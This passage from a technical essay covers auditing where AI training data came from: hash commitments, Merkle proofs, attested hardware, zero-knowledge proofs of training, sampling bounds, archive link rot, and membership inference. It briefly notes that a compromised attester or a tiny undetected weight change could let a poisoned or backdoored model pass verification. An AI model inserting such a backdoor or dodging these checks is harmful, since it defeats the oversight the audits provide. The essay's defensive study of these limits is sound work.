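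Some material has to be deleted immediately. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software connected the dataset to the models and datasets made from it. A developer can keep that connection without keeping the images. A table linking random identifiers to datasets and training runs would be enough to find everything downstream. The developer could also delete the images' web addresses, which might lead someone to other copies.

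## Protecting the record against falsification

A developer that never kept a lineage table can fabricate one just before an audit. Every row can have an identifier, an address and a reason code, and the tables may join perfectly because one program generated them all. Completeness is therefore weak evidence that a record is true. An outsider has more reason to believe the record if the developer locked its contents before having a motive to change them, and if someone else can check that the processing steps ran as described.

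### Committing to four records

A commitment is a published value that fixes data without revealing it. Balan and colleagues say it must be binding, so that nobody can later pass off different data as the original, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. A hash is binding in practice, but it hides only data that people can't guess. A developer should therefore add a random number to each predictable record before hashing it, and keep the number for the audit.

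Suppose a table of captures has four rows:

| Record | Document | Source | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening hours | Museum | None |
| 2 | Recipe | Food blog | All rights reserved |
| 3 | Essay | Author's site | Non-commercial use only |
| 4 | Weather report | Government office | Public domain |

If the developer published one hash of the whole table, an auditor would need every row to check any of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the rows separately and then combining the hashes in pairs:

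```
h1 = H(record 1)   h2 = H(record 2)   h3 = H(record 3)   h4 = H(record 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The developer publishes only the root. To show the author that record 3 is in the table, the developer gives her the record and two hashes, h4 and h12, which together make up an inclusion proof. She hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer had changed "Non-commercial use only" to "Any use with credit" after publishing, her result would not match. She learns nothing about the other three records.

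Doubling the number of records adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For the 38.7 billion documents that entered deduplication for Olmo 3, a proof would need 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) uses such a tree to protect traffic recordings. Each record at the bottom of the tree combines an identifier, a label, the hash of the raw recording and the hash of the features computed from it. A web corpus could combine the hashes of the capture and of the extracted text in the same way.

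The tree can be used to detect only changes made after the root is published. If the developer changes the essay's terms before then, every inclusion proof will still succeed. The safest time to publish the root is soon after the crawl, before the developer knows which pages will cause problems.

Outsiders also need a way to confirm the date. Dahme suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, such as a git repository, a blockchain or Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates. Git is the weakest of these, because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history unless other people hold copies. A developer could also publish roots for several versions of a table and later reveal whichever version is convenient. Naming the crawl or training run beside each root makes this harder.

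A digital signature shows who vouched for a root, but it may not stay secure for as long as the record matters. Dahme warns that someone with a future quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today and so fabricate old provenance records. The traffic system therefore uses ML-DSA, a newer signature standard designed to resist such an attack, but its hash tree needs no change.

### Linking each step to the one before

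A pipeline needs a root for the data before and after every step, and an entry that ties them together:

| Step | Input root | Hash of program and settings | Output root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | R0 | P1 | R1 |
| Deduplication | R1 | P2 | R2 |
| Tokenisation | R2 | P3 | R3 |

Each entry should also hold the hash of the previous entry and the root of the lineage table that the step wrote. An auditor checks that each step's output root matches the next step's input root. If someone added 10,000 documents to the corpus after deduplication, the tokeniser's input would no longer have the root R2 recorded in the deduplication entry. To hide this, they would have to rewrite that entry and every later one, because each entry holds the hash of the one before it. Publishing the hash of the last entry makes such rewriting detectable, because that hash would change.

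Real pipelines also merge data from several sources. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system in which each step's signed record contains the hashes of the signed records for all its inputs, so the chain becomes a graph in which a step can have several parents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar design called HvCoSS, which covers parts of the dataset, preprocessing scripts, training settings and model weights, and publishes one root for all of them on a blockchain.

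Ordinary tools for signing software largely overlook data lineage, according to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026). *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that adapts one of these tools, in-toto, to produce a signed list of a training job's inputs and outputs. The system so far supports only classification and regression on tables and images.

A chain of entries shows that each step's input matches the previous step's output, but it doesn't prove that the named program produced the files. A developer could delete awkward documents by hand, hash the remaining files, and record them as the output of "quality filter, version 3".

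### Three ways to show that a step ran as declared

An auditor can check the record of a processing step, such as deduplication, by running the step again. Otherwise, the developer can run the step on hardware that signs a report of what it ran, or supply a mathematical proof that the step was run as recorded.

| Method | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Must the auditor see the data? | Extra cost |
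|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The auditor's own computer | Yes | Running all or part of the step again |
| Attested hardware | The chip's maker and the machine's physical security | No | Around a tenth in tests of training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | No | Often many times the cost of the step |

**Replay.** An auditor who can't afford to replay a whole step can replay a random sample, chosen after the developer has published the roots. If a fraction *f* of the rows is false, a sample of *n* rows contains at least one of them with probability

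1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of rows are false, an auditor who checks a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to about 0.05% if only one row in a million is false. Sampling can therefore detect widespread falsification but is unlikely to detect a single altered essay. An author who suspects a particular row can ask the auditor to replay it.

Checking a sample works for steps that handle each document separately. It also works for the links in exact deduplication, since a removed document must have the same text hash as the copy that was kept. Near-duplicate groups are harder to check this way because they can depend on the whole collection.

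**Attested hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and that a chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer. An auditor can then check that the deduplication program with hash P2 ran on a genuine chip. The measurement covers the program but not its data, so software inside the protected area must also hash the input and output and include those hashes in the signed report. The system that Spoczynski and colleagues describe does this for every file a step reads or writes.

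Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that protection slowed training on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs by 10–13%, all of it from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes. Spoczynski and colleagues report an overhead of less than 8% in preliminary tests of fine-tuning. Neither figure is much use for estimating the overhead of cleaning a web crawl, which moves data quite differently.

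Some GPUs lack this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which an unprotected GPU does most of the computation and a protected processor recomputes a random part of it. This is again a replay check, but the protected processor performs it instead of an auditor.

Attackers with physical access to a machine have broken such protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, but this offers little assurance when the guards work for the developer under audit. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, as does *PAL*M* (2026), which describes hardware attestation for large generative models.

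A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a developer prove to an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that they have a page with hash A and that a specific extractor turns it into a text with hash B, without showing the auditor the page or the text. A true statement always passes the check, and a false one has only a negligible chance of passing.

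These proofs take a lot of computation because the developer has to express every operation as arithmetic on whole numbers in a large finite range. Machine learning mostly uses floating-point numbers, which are hard to convert to this form. The program also has to be public, or at least known to whoever checks the proof. Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training therefore exposes the training procedure and the model's architecture, which many companies treat as trade secrets. They suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue certificates.

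### The gap between raw data and training input

In March 2025, Balan and colleagues examined how much of the path from raw data to a model's answers existing cryptographic methods cover. They found methods for individual stages, including training, but no system that connected all the stages. The first gap they identified was between the raw data and the training input, where developers select, clean and convert documents.

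Selection is hard to prove when an AI model makes the decisions, because the developer needs a proof of the model's output for each document. Conversion is hard to prove because files arrive in many formats. For example, if a camera has signed a JPEG, the proof has to cover the decompression that produces the grid of pixels used for training.

Balan and colleagues found little work on either problem. One system, ezDPS, can prove that two standard mathematical transformations of data were done correctly. Another can do the same for table operations such as filtering, sorting and joining. The second system would help with a migration like Anna Smith's, but it doesn't cover the conversions that prepare data for a particular model.

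They collected these costs from the literature:

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | Permitted edits to an image of 128 by 128 pixels | 306 seconds, plus 367 seconds to generate keys |
| A redaction scheme by Ko and colleagues | That someone only blanked out parts of an ultra-high-definition image | Under 1 second |
| VeriML | Training a small image classifier with a batch size of 128 | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 seconds for the computation itself |
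| zkDL | One update of a network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| A proof of nanoGPT's output | That a small language model produced a given result | 46 seconds |
| ZKAudit | An audit of a model and its training data | $108 for a copyright audit, up to $8,456 for the most thorough kind |

The image results show how quickly a specialised method can improve on a general one. But if a filter used a model that took as long to prove as nanoGPT, a single prover would need about 14,000 years to prove one decision for each of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web corpus. Many filters are much simpler, and provers can work in parallel, but proving every decision would still take far too much computation to be practical.

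ZKAudit comes closer than any other system in the table to answering an author's question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes its two stages. The developer first commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Later, an auditor can ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the committed data, which could be a search for the essay, with a proof that the result is correct. A developer that answered "no" would then have to prove it, although the answer would still depend on what the search counted as a match.

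To connect the stages, Balan and colleagues propose that each step verify the commitments from the previous step, run, commit to its own output, and prove that it did all this honestly. In effect, this attaches a proof to each entry in the chain. They advise against a single proof for the whole pipeline because developers might have to redesign it for every new data format or model. Linking separate proofs is difficult, however, because proof systems round numbers differently, so one system's output may not match the input another requires.

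Later work has narrowed the gap mainly by avoiding computationally heavy proofs. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model is linked to datasets approved by an authority, without proving the training computation. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes FG-Trac, which keeps a verifiable record of how a pipeline uses each sample. *Atlas*, published a month before the gap analysis, describes a system designed to attest data processing as well as training, but both of its case studies were about adapting existing models. For a web crawl, the realistic choices are still attested hardware and replay.

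### Proof of training data

The methods so far protect the corpus, but a developer could produce a perfectly honest corpus and train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a model. Their own protocol relies on statistics and partial replay, because they considered full cryptographic proofs too slow. It works as follows:

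1. The developer hashes every training item, joins the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The developer holds back the items at the end of the order for testing.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves its weights, in files called checkpoints.
4. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
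5. The auditor confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question, recomputes the seed, and checks the starting weights and the order.
6. For each interval between checkpoints, the auditor tests a sample of items, such as 1%, to see whether the model had just learned them.
7. The auditor looks for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's performance on the held-back items.
8. The auditor retrains any suspicious intervals, and some random ones, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the reported ones.

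The seed in the first step is

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

where *d₁* to *dₐ* are the items, *r* is the random number and ‖ means joining. Without this rule, a dishonest developer could look for a false dataset, together with convenient starting weights or a convenient order, that seemed to lead to the real model. With it, changing one bit of one item produces a new seed and a completely different order, which the real checkpoints won't match. The developer therefore can't easily substitute another dataset after training, even if nobody published a commitment beforehand.

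The sixth step relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues found in their experiments. A model predicts an item unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. They measure this for item *d* and weights *W* as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back items − loss on d

where the loss is higher when the model predicts a text badly. If the developer reports the data honestly, *M* tends to jump in the interval where the item was used.

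To test the protocol, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined the memorisation effect in other models with up to 1 billion parameters. They simulated several kinds of fraud. When they joined the checkpoints of two different runs, the weights jumped and the model showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Checkpoints invented by averaging real ones failed the memorisation test. The tests could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in an interval.

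Hidden extra data was harder to find because the auditor doesn't have the hidden items and so can't run the memorisation test on them. But when Choi and colleagues added 5% undisclosed computer code to one interval, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining confirmed the fraud.

The new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting retraining. The GPT-2 run had 18 intervals, so retraining one would add about 5.6%.

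Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol will probably not catch someone who adds a modest amount of data to a few intervals. It therefore can't yet detect copyright violations, and it would not help a writer trying to find out whether a single essay was used. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, which is a serious limitation now that developers use reinforcement learning so heavily. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. The protocol has no proof of security, so a more sophisticated fraud may defeat it.

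### Verifiable fine-tuning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, replace the statistical tests with zero-knowledge proofs, but only for fine-tuning. They also use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, which greatly reduces what they have to prove. The protocol has five stages:

1. **Commit.** The developer builds a Merkle tree of the training examples and publishes its root, the hash of the starting model and the hash of a document that states the training rules. Each leaf of the tree covers an example's text, source, licence and a hash of the preprocessing code.
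2. **Sample.** The program chooses each batch from the tree. It can use a public seed, which lets anyone repeat the choice, or keep the choice secret and prove only that the examples belong to the tree.
3. **Prove each update.** The developer proves that the batch and the declared training rule produced the new weights.
4. **Combine.** A program folds the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. **Verify.** The auditor checks the final proof against the published values.

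The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on medical examples in each pass through the data. An auditor can confirm that the limit was met without seeing which examples the developer used.

The main tests used 200,000 English instruction-and-response pairs, with sequences of 2,048 tokens. The rank in the table sets the size of the added matrices:

| Measurement | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
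| Time to prove one training step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Time to check the final proof | 0.181 seconds | 0.183 seconds |

Proving is slow, though checking a proof is almost instant. One pass through 200,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8 if the steps run one after another. Combining 10,000 step proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and the final proof was 4.1 megabytes. Doubling the sequence length raised the time per step to 40 seconds. Akgül and colleagues don't name the starting model or give its size in their description of the experiments, so these times are a poor guide to how long proving would take for any particular model.

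The protocol doesn't prove what happened before training. The hash of the preprocessing code identifies the program the developer named, but the proof starts from the prepared text, so it doesn't show that this program produced it. The proof also doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model, which could include the author's essay.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that extending such proofs to a full training run remains impractical. In their method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An author could use this to test her essay, since a model that predicts it unusually well may have memorised it. But the proof doesn't involve the training data, so poor predictions would not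 show that the developer left the essay out.

### What a valid proof leaves open

| Evidence | What it shows | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Root in a public log | The table has not changed since that date | Anything the developer entered earlier |
| Signed chain of entries | The files fit together, and someone vouched for them | Which programs made the files, and whether the developer used other data |
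| Replay or attestation of a step | The declared program turned this input into this output | Where the input came from |
| Proof of training data | The checkpoints fit the declared data, with no large additions detected | The source of the data, and whether there were small additions |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | The committed examples and declared rules produced the fine-tuned weights | The source and preprocessing of the examples, and the starting model's data |

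A proof that weights came from committed data doesn't show that the data came from the named source. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns a simpler kind of model, formally defines a proof of training as showing that the developer knows a dataset from which the declared algorithm produces the model. A developer could copy the essay from the aggregator, enter the magazine's address in the Merkle tree, and then prove every later step honestly.

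Checking the source requires evidence from someone other than the developer. A publisher can sign the files it supplies, as some cameras sign photographs under C2PA. Balan and colleagues describe a proposal in which a proof of training also shows that the developer holds valid signatures for its input data. Web pages rarely have such signatures. Normal web encryption lets a visitor confirm that a page came from the site, but it leaves the visitor no proof to show anyone else later. The best available evidence is often in an independent archive such as Common Crawl, because an auditor can hash the archive's copy of a capture and compare the result with the hash in the developer's table.

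A signed table does not show that the developer used no other data. A complete proof of training from random starting weights would rule out training on a hidden corpus, since that would change the weights. But the developer could still train a teacher model on the hidden corpus, use it to generate new text, and commit to that text as if it had no earlier origin.

Proofs that a developer has removed data have similar limits. Balan and colleagues describe a system that can prove an item is no longer in a committed dataset. The developer could put the item back later, so the person who asked for its removal has to check every later version too. The proof also misses near-copies because their hashes differ.

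### The objection that hashes require exact copies

A hash is useful only if the data stays the same, and cleaning is meant to change it. Cryptographic checks may therefore seem unsuited to the steps where records get lost.

A chain of commitments requires an exact match only between the output of one step and the input of the next, where nothing should change. It can therefore be used even when cleansing, deduplication or format conversion makes the last file differ from the first. Replay, attested hardware or a proof can show that the change made within each step was the declared one. For images, Balan and colleagues describe VerITAS, which proves that a cropped or resized picture came from a signed original by a permitted edit.

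Training is harder to check because two runs on the same data can give slightly different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus would use attestation, but acknowledge that this shifts trust to whoever attests. An attacker who compromised that party, or the training environment it vouches for, could obtain a valid provenance record for a poisoned run.

The other approach is to accept results that are close enough. Choi and colleagues compare retrained weights within a tolerance, so the auditor doesn't need to reproduce every bit. Akgül and colleagues limit the rounding and approximation errors that their proofs allow. But a tolerance leaves room for deliberate changes. Choi and colleagues warn that their protocol can't detect very small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor.

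## Checking a finished corpus

Commitments and attested hardware help only if the developer set them up before the pipeline ran. An auditor often arrives afterwards and receives the corpus with whatever records the developer kept. If these include lineage tables, a log of rejected items and the stored input, the auditor can reconcile the counts, trace items in both directions and replay steps. Counting should come first because it takes little effort and shows whether the tables are complete enough for tracing.

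### Reconciling the counts

Every item that enters a step should leave it in some recorded way. For a filter or a deduplication step,

items in = items out + items logged as rejected or merged

A step that splits documents produces more items than it receives, so the auditor checks that every input has at least one output or a rejection. For packing, the auditor counts tokens, because a program can drop the end of a document and keep the rest.

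The counts for an invented pipeline might look like this:

| Step | In | Out | Logged as rejected or merged | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Quality filter | 990,000 | 590,000 | 397,000 | 3,000 missing |
| Deduplication | 590,000 | 350,000 | 240,000 | None |
| Tokenisation | 352,000 | 352,000 | 0 | 2,000 more than deduplication wrote |

A crashed job may have lost the 3,000 missing documents, or somebody may have deleted them by hand. The 2,000 extra documents are more worrying for an audit of origin, because they came from outside the declared pipeline and no table records their source. The figures within the tokenisation row balance, so the auditor would notice the extra documents only by comparing that row with the one above.

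Totals can also match by accident or because someone made them match. If someone swapped 500 documents for 500 others, every count would still be right. The auditor should therefore join the tables and list the outputs that have no input and the inputs that have no recorded outcome. Both lists should be empty. Counting by source also helps the auditor trace missing documents. If a publisher supplied 40,000 articles and the tables account for 31,000, the auditor can ask the publisher about the other 9,000.

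A discrepancy is a reason to ask for the log, but it doesn't prove fraud. The mismatch in Olmo 3's published filter counts, for example, probably has an innocent cause.

### Tracing a random sample back to the source

The auditor next draws documents at random from the final corpus and uses the tables to trace each one back to a capture or a supplied file. The auditor fetches the capture, preferably from an archive that the developer doesn't control, and compares its hash with the recorded one. The auditor then checks that the page contains the text and that the recorded terms match those on the page. The developer should hand over the tables before learning which documents are in the sample.

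A trace can fail because a row is missing, because the capture doesn't exist, or because the capture contains something else. Even when the trace leads to the right page, the licence may be wrong. The auditor has to count an untraceable document as a failure. Replacing it with the next one on the list would make the record look better than it is, since lost addresses are among the errors the test is meant to find.

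Suppose the auditor traces *n* documents and finds no errors. If a share *p* of the whole corpus has a wrong or missing origin, the chance of drawing *n* good documents in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the error rate were higher than this bound, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no errors. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size.

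| Documents traced without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad documents this allows among 9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 470 million |
| 299 | 1% | 97 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.7 million |
| About 3 million | One in a million | 9,700 |

A sample of 299 documents gives almost the same bound for a corpus of 9.7 billion documents as for one of 100,000. But 1% of 9.7 billion is still 97 million documents. If one of the 299 documents is bad, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

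The last row matters most to individual authors and site owners. If 9,700 documents came from a site that has withdrawn its permission, they make up one in a million of the corpus, and the auditor would have to draw about three million documents for a 95% chance of including one. A computer can easily compare three million hashes, but a person has to read the licence terms. At ten minutes a document, even 299 documents would take about 50 hours.

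The bound applies only to the collection the auditor sampled. The Olmo 3 pool contains 9.7 billion web documents, but the final training mix used about 3.15 billion of them, so an auditor who wants to know about the training data should sample the mix. Small sources need their own samples, because a source that supplies 0.1% of a corpus will most likely contribute nothing to a sample of 299. To get a 1% bound for each of thirty sources, an auditor has to trace 299 documents from each, or 8,970 in total.

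### Tracing sources forward to their fate

A backward trace starts from an item that survived, so it can't show what was lost. If the customer migration had dropped a fourth customer altogether, every row in the new database would still trace correctly to its old records. To find such losses, the auditor samples the inputs and traces each one forward.

Where possible, the list of inputs should come from someone other than the developer, because a developer who wants to hide a source will leave it off the list. For example, Common Crawl publishes an index of the captures in each snapshot, and a publisher knows which files it supplied.

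The records should show what happened to every sampled input. It may be in the corpus, under its own identifier or as several passages, or it may have been merged into a document that was kept, as captures 2 and 4 of the essay were merged into document 1. Otherwise, a log should record why it was rejected. The most obvious failure is an input that doesn't appear in any table. If the records are correct for all 299 randomly chosen inputs, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of inputs that were lost or misrecorded.

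The log may list an input as rejected even though its text is in the corpus. This is not necessarily an error, since a blocklist may have rejected an aggregator's copy of an essay while the magazine's copy passed. The auditor should therefore search the corpus for a rejected item's text as well as its identifier.

When a source is withdrawn, the auditor has to trace every item from it, not just a sample, because even one remaining document is a failure. This is usually feasible, since even 9,700 documents are far fewer than the three million random draws it would take to find one of them.

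### Replaying steps on stored input

In the last test, the auditor runs the recorded program on a sample of the stored input and compares the hash of each result with the hash in the table. For near-duplicate groups, the auditor runs the program on the full collection instead of a sample.

The pattern of mismatches often points to the cause. If nearly every document differs, and only by a space or a line break, the auditor is probably using the wrong software version or setting. If 298 of 299 documents match exactly and one has a different paragraph, someone may have edited that document by hand. If deduplication kept a different copy from a group of duplicates, the program may simply have read its files in another order.

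If a document's input no longer exists, the auditor should report the document as untested. Replay also does not verify the stored input itself, so only a comparison with an outside copy could reveal that the developer altered a page before storing it.

### Searching for a source when the record is gone

If the developer kept only the text, the auditor can take a few long, distinctive sentences from a document and search for them in a large collection of web text that still has its web addresses. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) describes a system that finds exact strings in 46 terabytes of internet text and retrieves the documents that contain them. Its compressed index takes 7% of the space of a conventional suffix array. Building the index took 50 days on one machine and would take 19 hours on 75. Anyone can search it through a public web page.

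Searching for sentences from several parts of the document can help identify its origin. If they all lead to one page, that page is a good candidate for the source. If they lead to different pages, somebody may have compiled the document from several sources.

Exact search still works when a footer has been deleted, since the other sentences match. It works poorly when there are small changes throughout a text, as the earlier test on renamed variables showed. However, in that test, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* found that exact matching beat a rival method on windows of seven tokens, which are so short that they rarely include a renamed variable.

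Near-duplicate search tolerates more editing, but it misses some pairs near its threshold, as the figures for RefinedGAW's band settings showed. If the auditor and the developer used different extractors, their copies of the same page will also look less similar than they are.

### Why a match finds a copy

A successful search shows that a page contained the same words when a crawler visited it, but not that the developer took the words from that page. A search for the essay would return all five captures on three sites, and the developer may have used any of them, or a ready-made dataset that included one. The true source may also be missing from the auditor's collection, in which case the best match is certain to be a copy.

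Errors and other quirks in the text can help narrow down its possible sources. If the corpus version contains a typing error that appears only on the aggregator's page, it probably came from that page or a copy of it. A wording that the author used only between March and June 2023 gives a range of dates for the source version. Run-together table columns, like the "08080" in the Pokémon page, suggest which program extracted the text. This evidence is circumstantial, but it can be quite strong when several clues agree.

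Cleansing tends to remove these clues. Normalising spelling and deleting bylines make the copies more alike, so a corpus is hardest to trace when it has no records and its text has been thoroughly cleaned.

### Dead links and changed pages

An address in the record is useful only while somebody can still see what was there. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* reports that 38% of the web pages in its 2013 sample were no longer accessible a decade later. The sample came from Common Crawl, which also supplies much training data. *pew research on link rot* (2024), a post on DSHR's Blog, distinguishes this problem, link rot, from content drift, in which the address still works but the page's content has changed. Drift is arguably worse for an auditor because a dead link is obvious, but a changed page can make an accurate record look false or a false one look plausible.

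Web archives make up part of the loss. In April 2026, Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* checked the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study against the Wayback Machine, its public collection of saved pages:

| State of the address | Share |
|---|---|
| Live, with an archived copy | 56% |
| Live, with no archived copy | 18% |
| Dead, with an archived copy | 16% |
| Dead, with no archived copy | About 10% |

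The auditor could see fewer of the older pages. Of the general web pages from 2013, 38% were dead, including about 15% that had copies in the archive. That leaves roughly 23% that the auditor could see neither live nor in the archive. The figures for recent years look better than they should, because the Wayback Machine has taken in recent Common Crawl data and Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl.

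These numbers are probably too optimistic for an audit. The study relied on servers' status codes and did not look at the pages, so it counted error pages as live if the server wrongly reported success. It also checked only whether the archive had ever saved a copy of each address, but an auditor needs a copy from about the right date. If a page changes often, a copy from two years later may not help.

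Future audits may have fewer archived copies to check against. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, the Nieman Journalism Lab counted more than 340 local news sites that restrict the Internet Archive's access to their stories. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) adds that the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and USA Today Co. began blocking it for fear that AI companies would take training data from its collection. The fear is understandable, but a publisher that blocks the archive will have to rely on its own records in a dispute. An independent, dated copy is among the best evidence of what an article contained and what terms the site stated.

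### Tracing a model's output to an open corpus

Sometimes the auditor starts from something a model wrote. If the complete training data is available, *OLMoTrace* describes a way to find the documents that share wording with the answer. The tool uses a suffix array and works in five steps:

1. For each position in the answer, it looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in the sorted index. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough.
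2. It keeps the passages made of the rarest words, up to 5% of the answer's length in tokens. For an answer of 458 tokens, that means 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the question and the whole answer.

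This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The developers had GPT-4o grade the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. GPT-4o's grades agreed fairly well with a human expert's (correlation 0.73). So the typical top result is related to the answer but is often not an obvious source for it.

Because the ten documents are chosen at random, an audit can miss the author's own page. If a sentence from the essay occurs on 4,000 pages, that page has a 0.25% chance of being among the ten. An auditor who needs a complete list should query the underlying index directly.

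The tool's developers warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. A model may have learned a sentence from one page or many, or composed it from parts. The match shows only that the words were in the training data, which an auditor can't learn from the answer alone.

### Finding the source of a fact

A model can also repeat a fact from a document without repeating its wording. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested how well current methods find the source document when this happens. With real documents, nobody knows for certain where a model learned a fact, so the researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that do not exist. They then trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and several kinds of variant.

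Some variants were paraphrases, and others put the same facts in a different context. A third kind, the anti-documents, kept the topic and much of the wording but deleted or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method based only on text similarity will tend to select anti-documents, which can't be the source of the answer.

The researchers asked each model short questions about the articles and gave its answers to the search methods. A method succeeded if a correct document was among its first ten results. They also disguised the questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly. The table gives average success rates for the nine models:

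| Form of the question | Best existing search method | Search combined with the model's internal activity | Ranker trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

Even the trained ranker missed the source of nearly a quarter of the answers to plain questions and more than four-fifths of the answers to indirect ones. MinHash works well for comparing whole pages, but it almost never found the source for the two larger models with full results in the paper. This is unsurprising, since a short answer shares few word sequences with a whole article.

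An auditor should expect worse results on a real corpus. The models had read each text three times, and the search covered only a few thousand articles and their variants. The ranker was also trained on answers with known sources, which an auditor of an unlabelled corpus would not have. The figures for existing methods also overstate their performance, because the researchers picked the best of eleven methods after seeing the results for each model and form of question.

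A paraphrase counted as a correct result. This is reasonable for a test of where a fact appears, but success doesn't identify which version the model learned from. In a real dispute, the original and the paraphrase might belong to different people. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence for a person to inspect, not a definitive claim about what caused the answer.

### Membership inference

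An auditor who has the model but not the corpus is left with membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Like the memorisation test in proof of training data, most methods rely on a model predicting texts it was trained on slightly better than comparable new ones. One of the simplest, Zlib, compares the model's prediction error with the size of the text after ordinary file compression, so that a repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data merely because it is easy to predict. These methods need the probability the model gives each token, which the auditor may have to get from the developer.

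Researchers usually report the accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The two best methods, one of which was Zlib, averaged 0.68. On data from pre-training, the first and largest stage, no method that works without labelled examples averaged more than 0.61.

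The type of text made a large difference. The more effective methods had an average AUC of 0.50 for academic papers, 0.62 for web pages and 0.86 for purpose-built mathematics problems. On one set of those problems, results were nearly perfect for the larger Olmo 3 model. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to check whether a developer trained on an essay, though it may be a reasonable way to check for a mathematics test.

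Suppose a method flags 15% of training texts and 5% of others, which would be plausible for an AUC near 0.68. If 100 of 1,000 suspected texts were in the training data, the auditor would flag 15 of them along with 45 texts that were not. Three-quarters of the flagged texts would be false positives, and the method would miss 85 of the 100 training texts.

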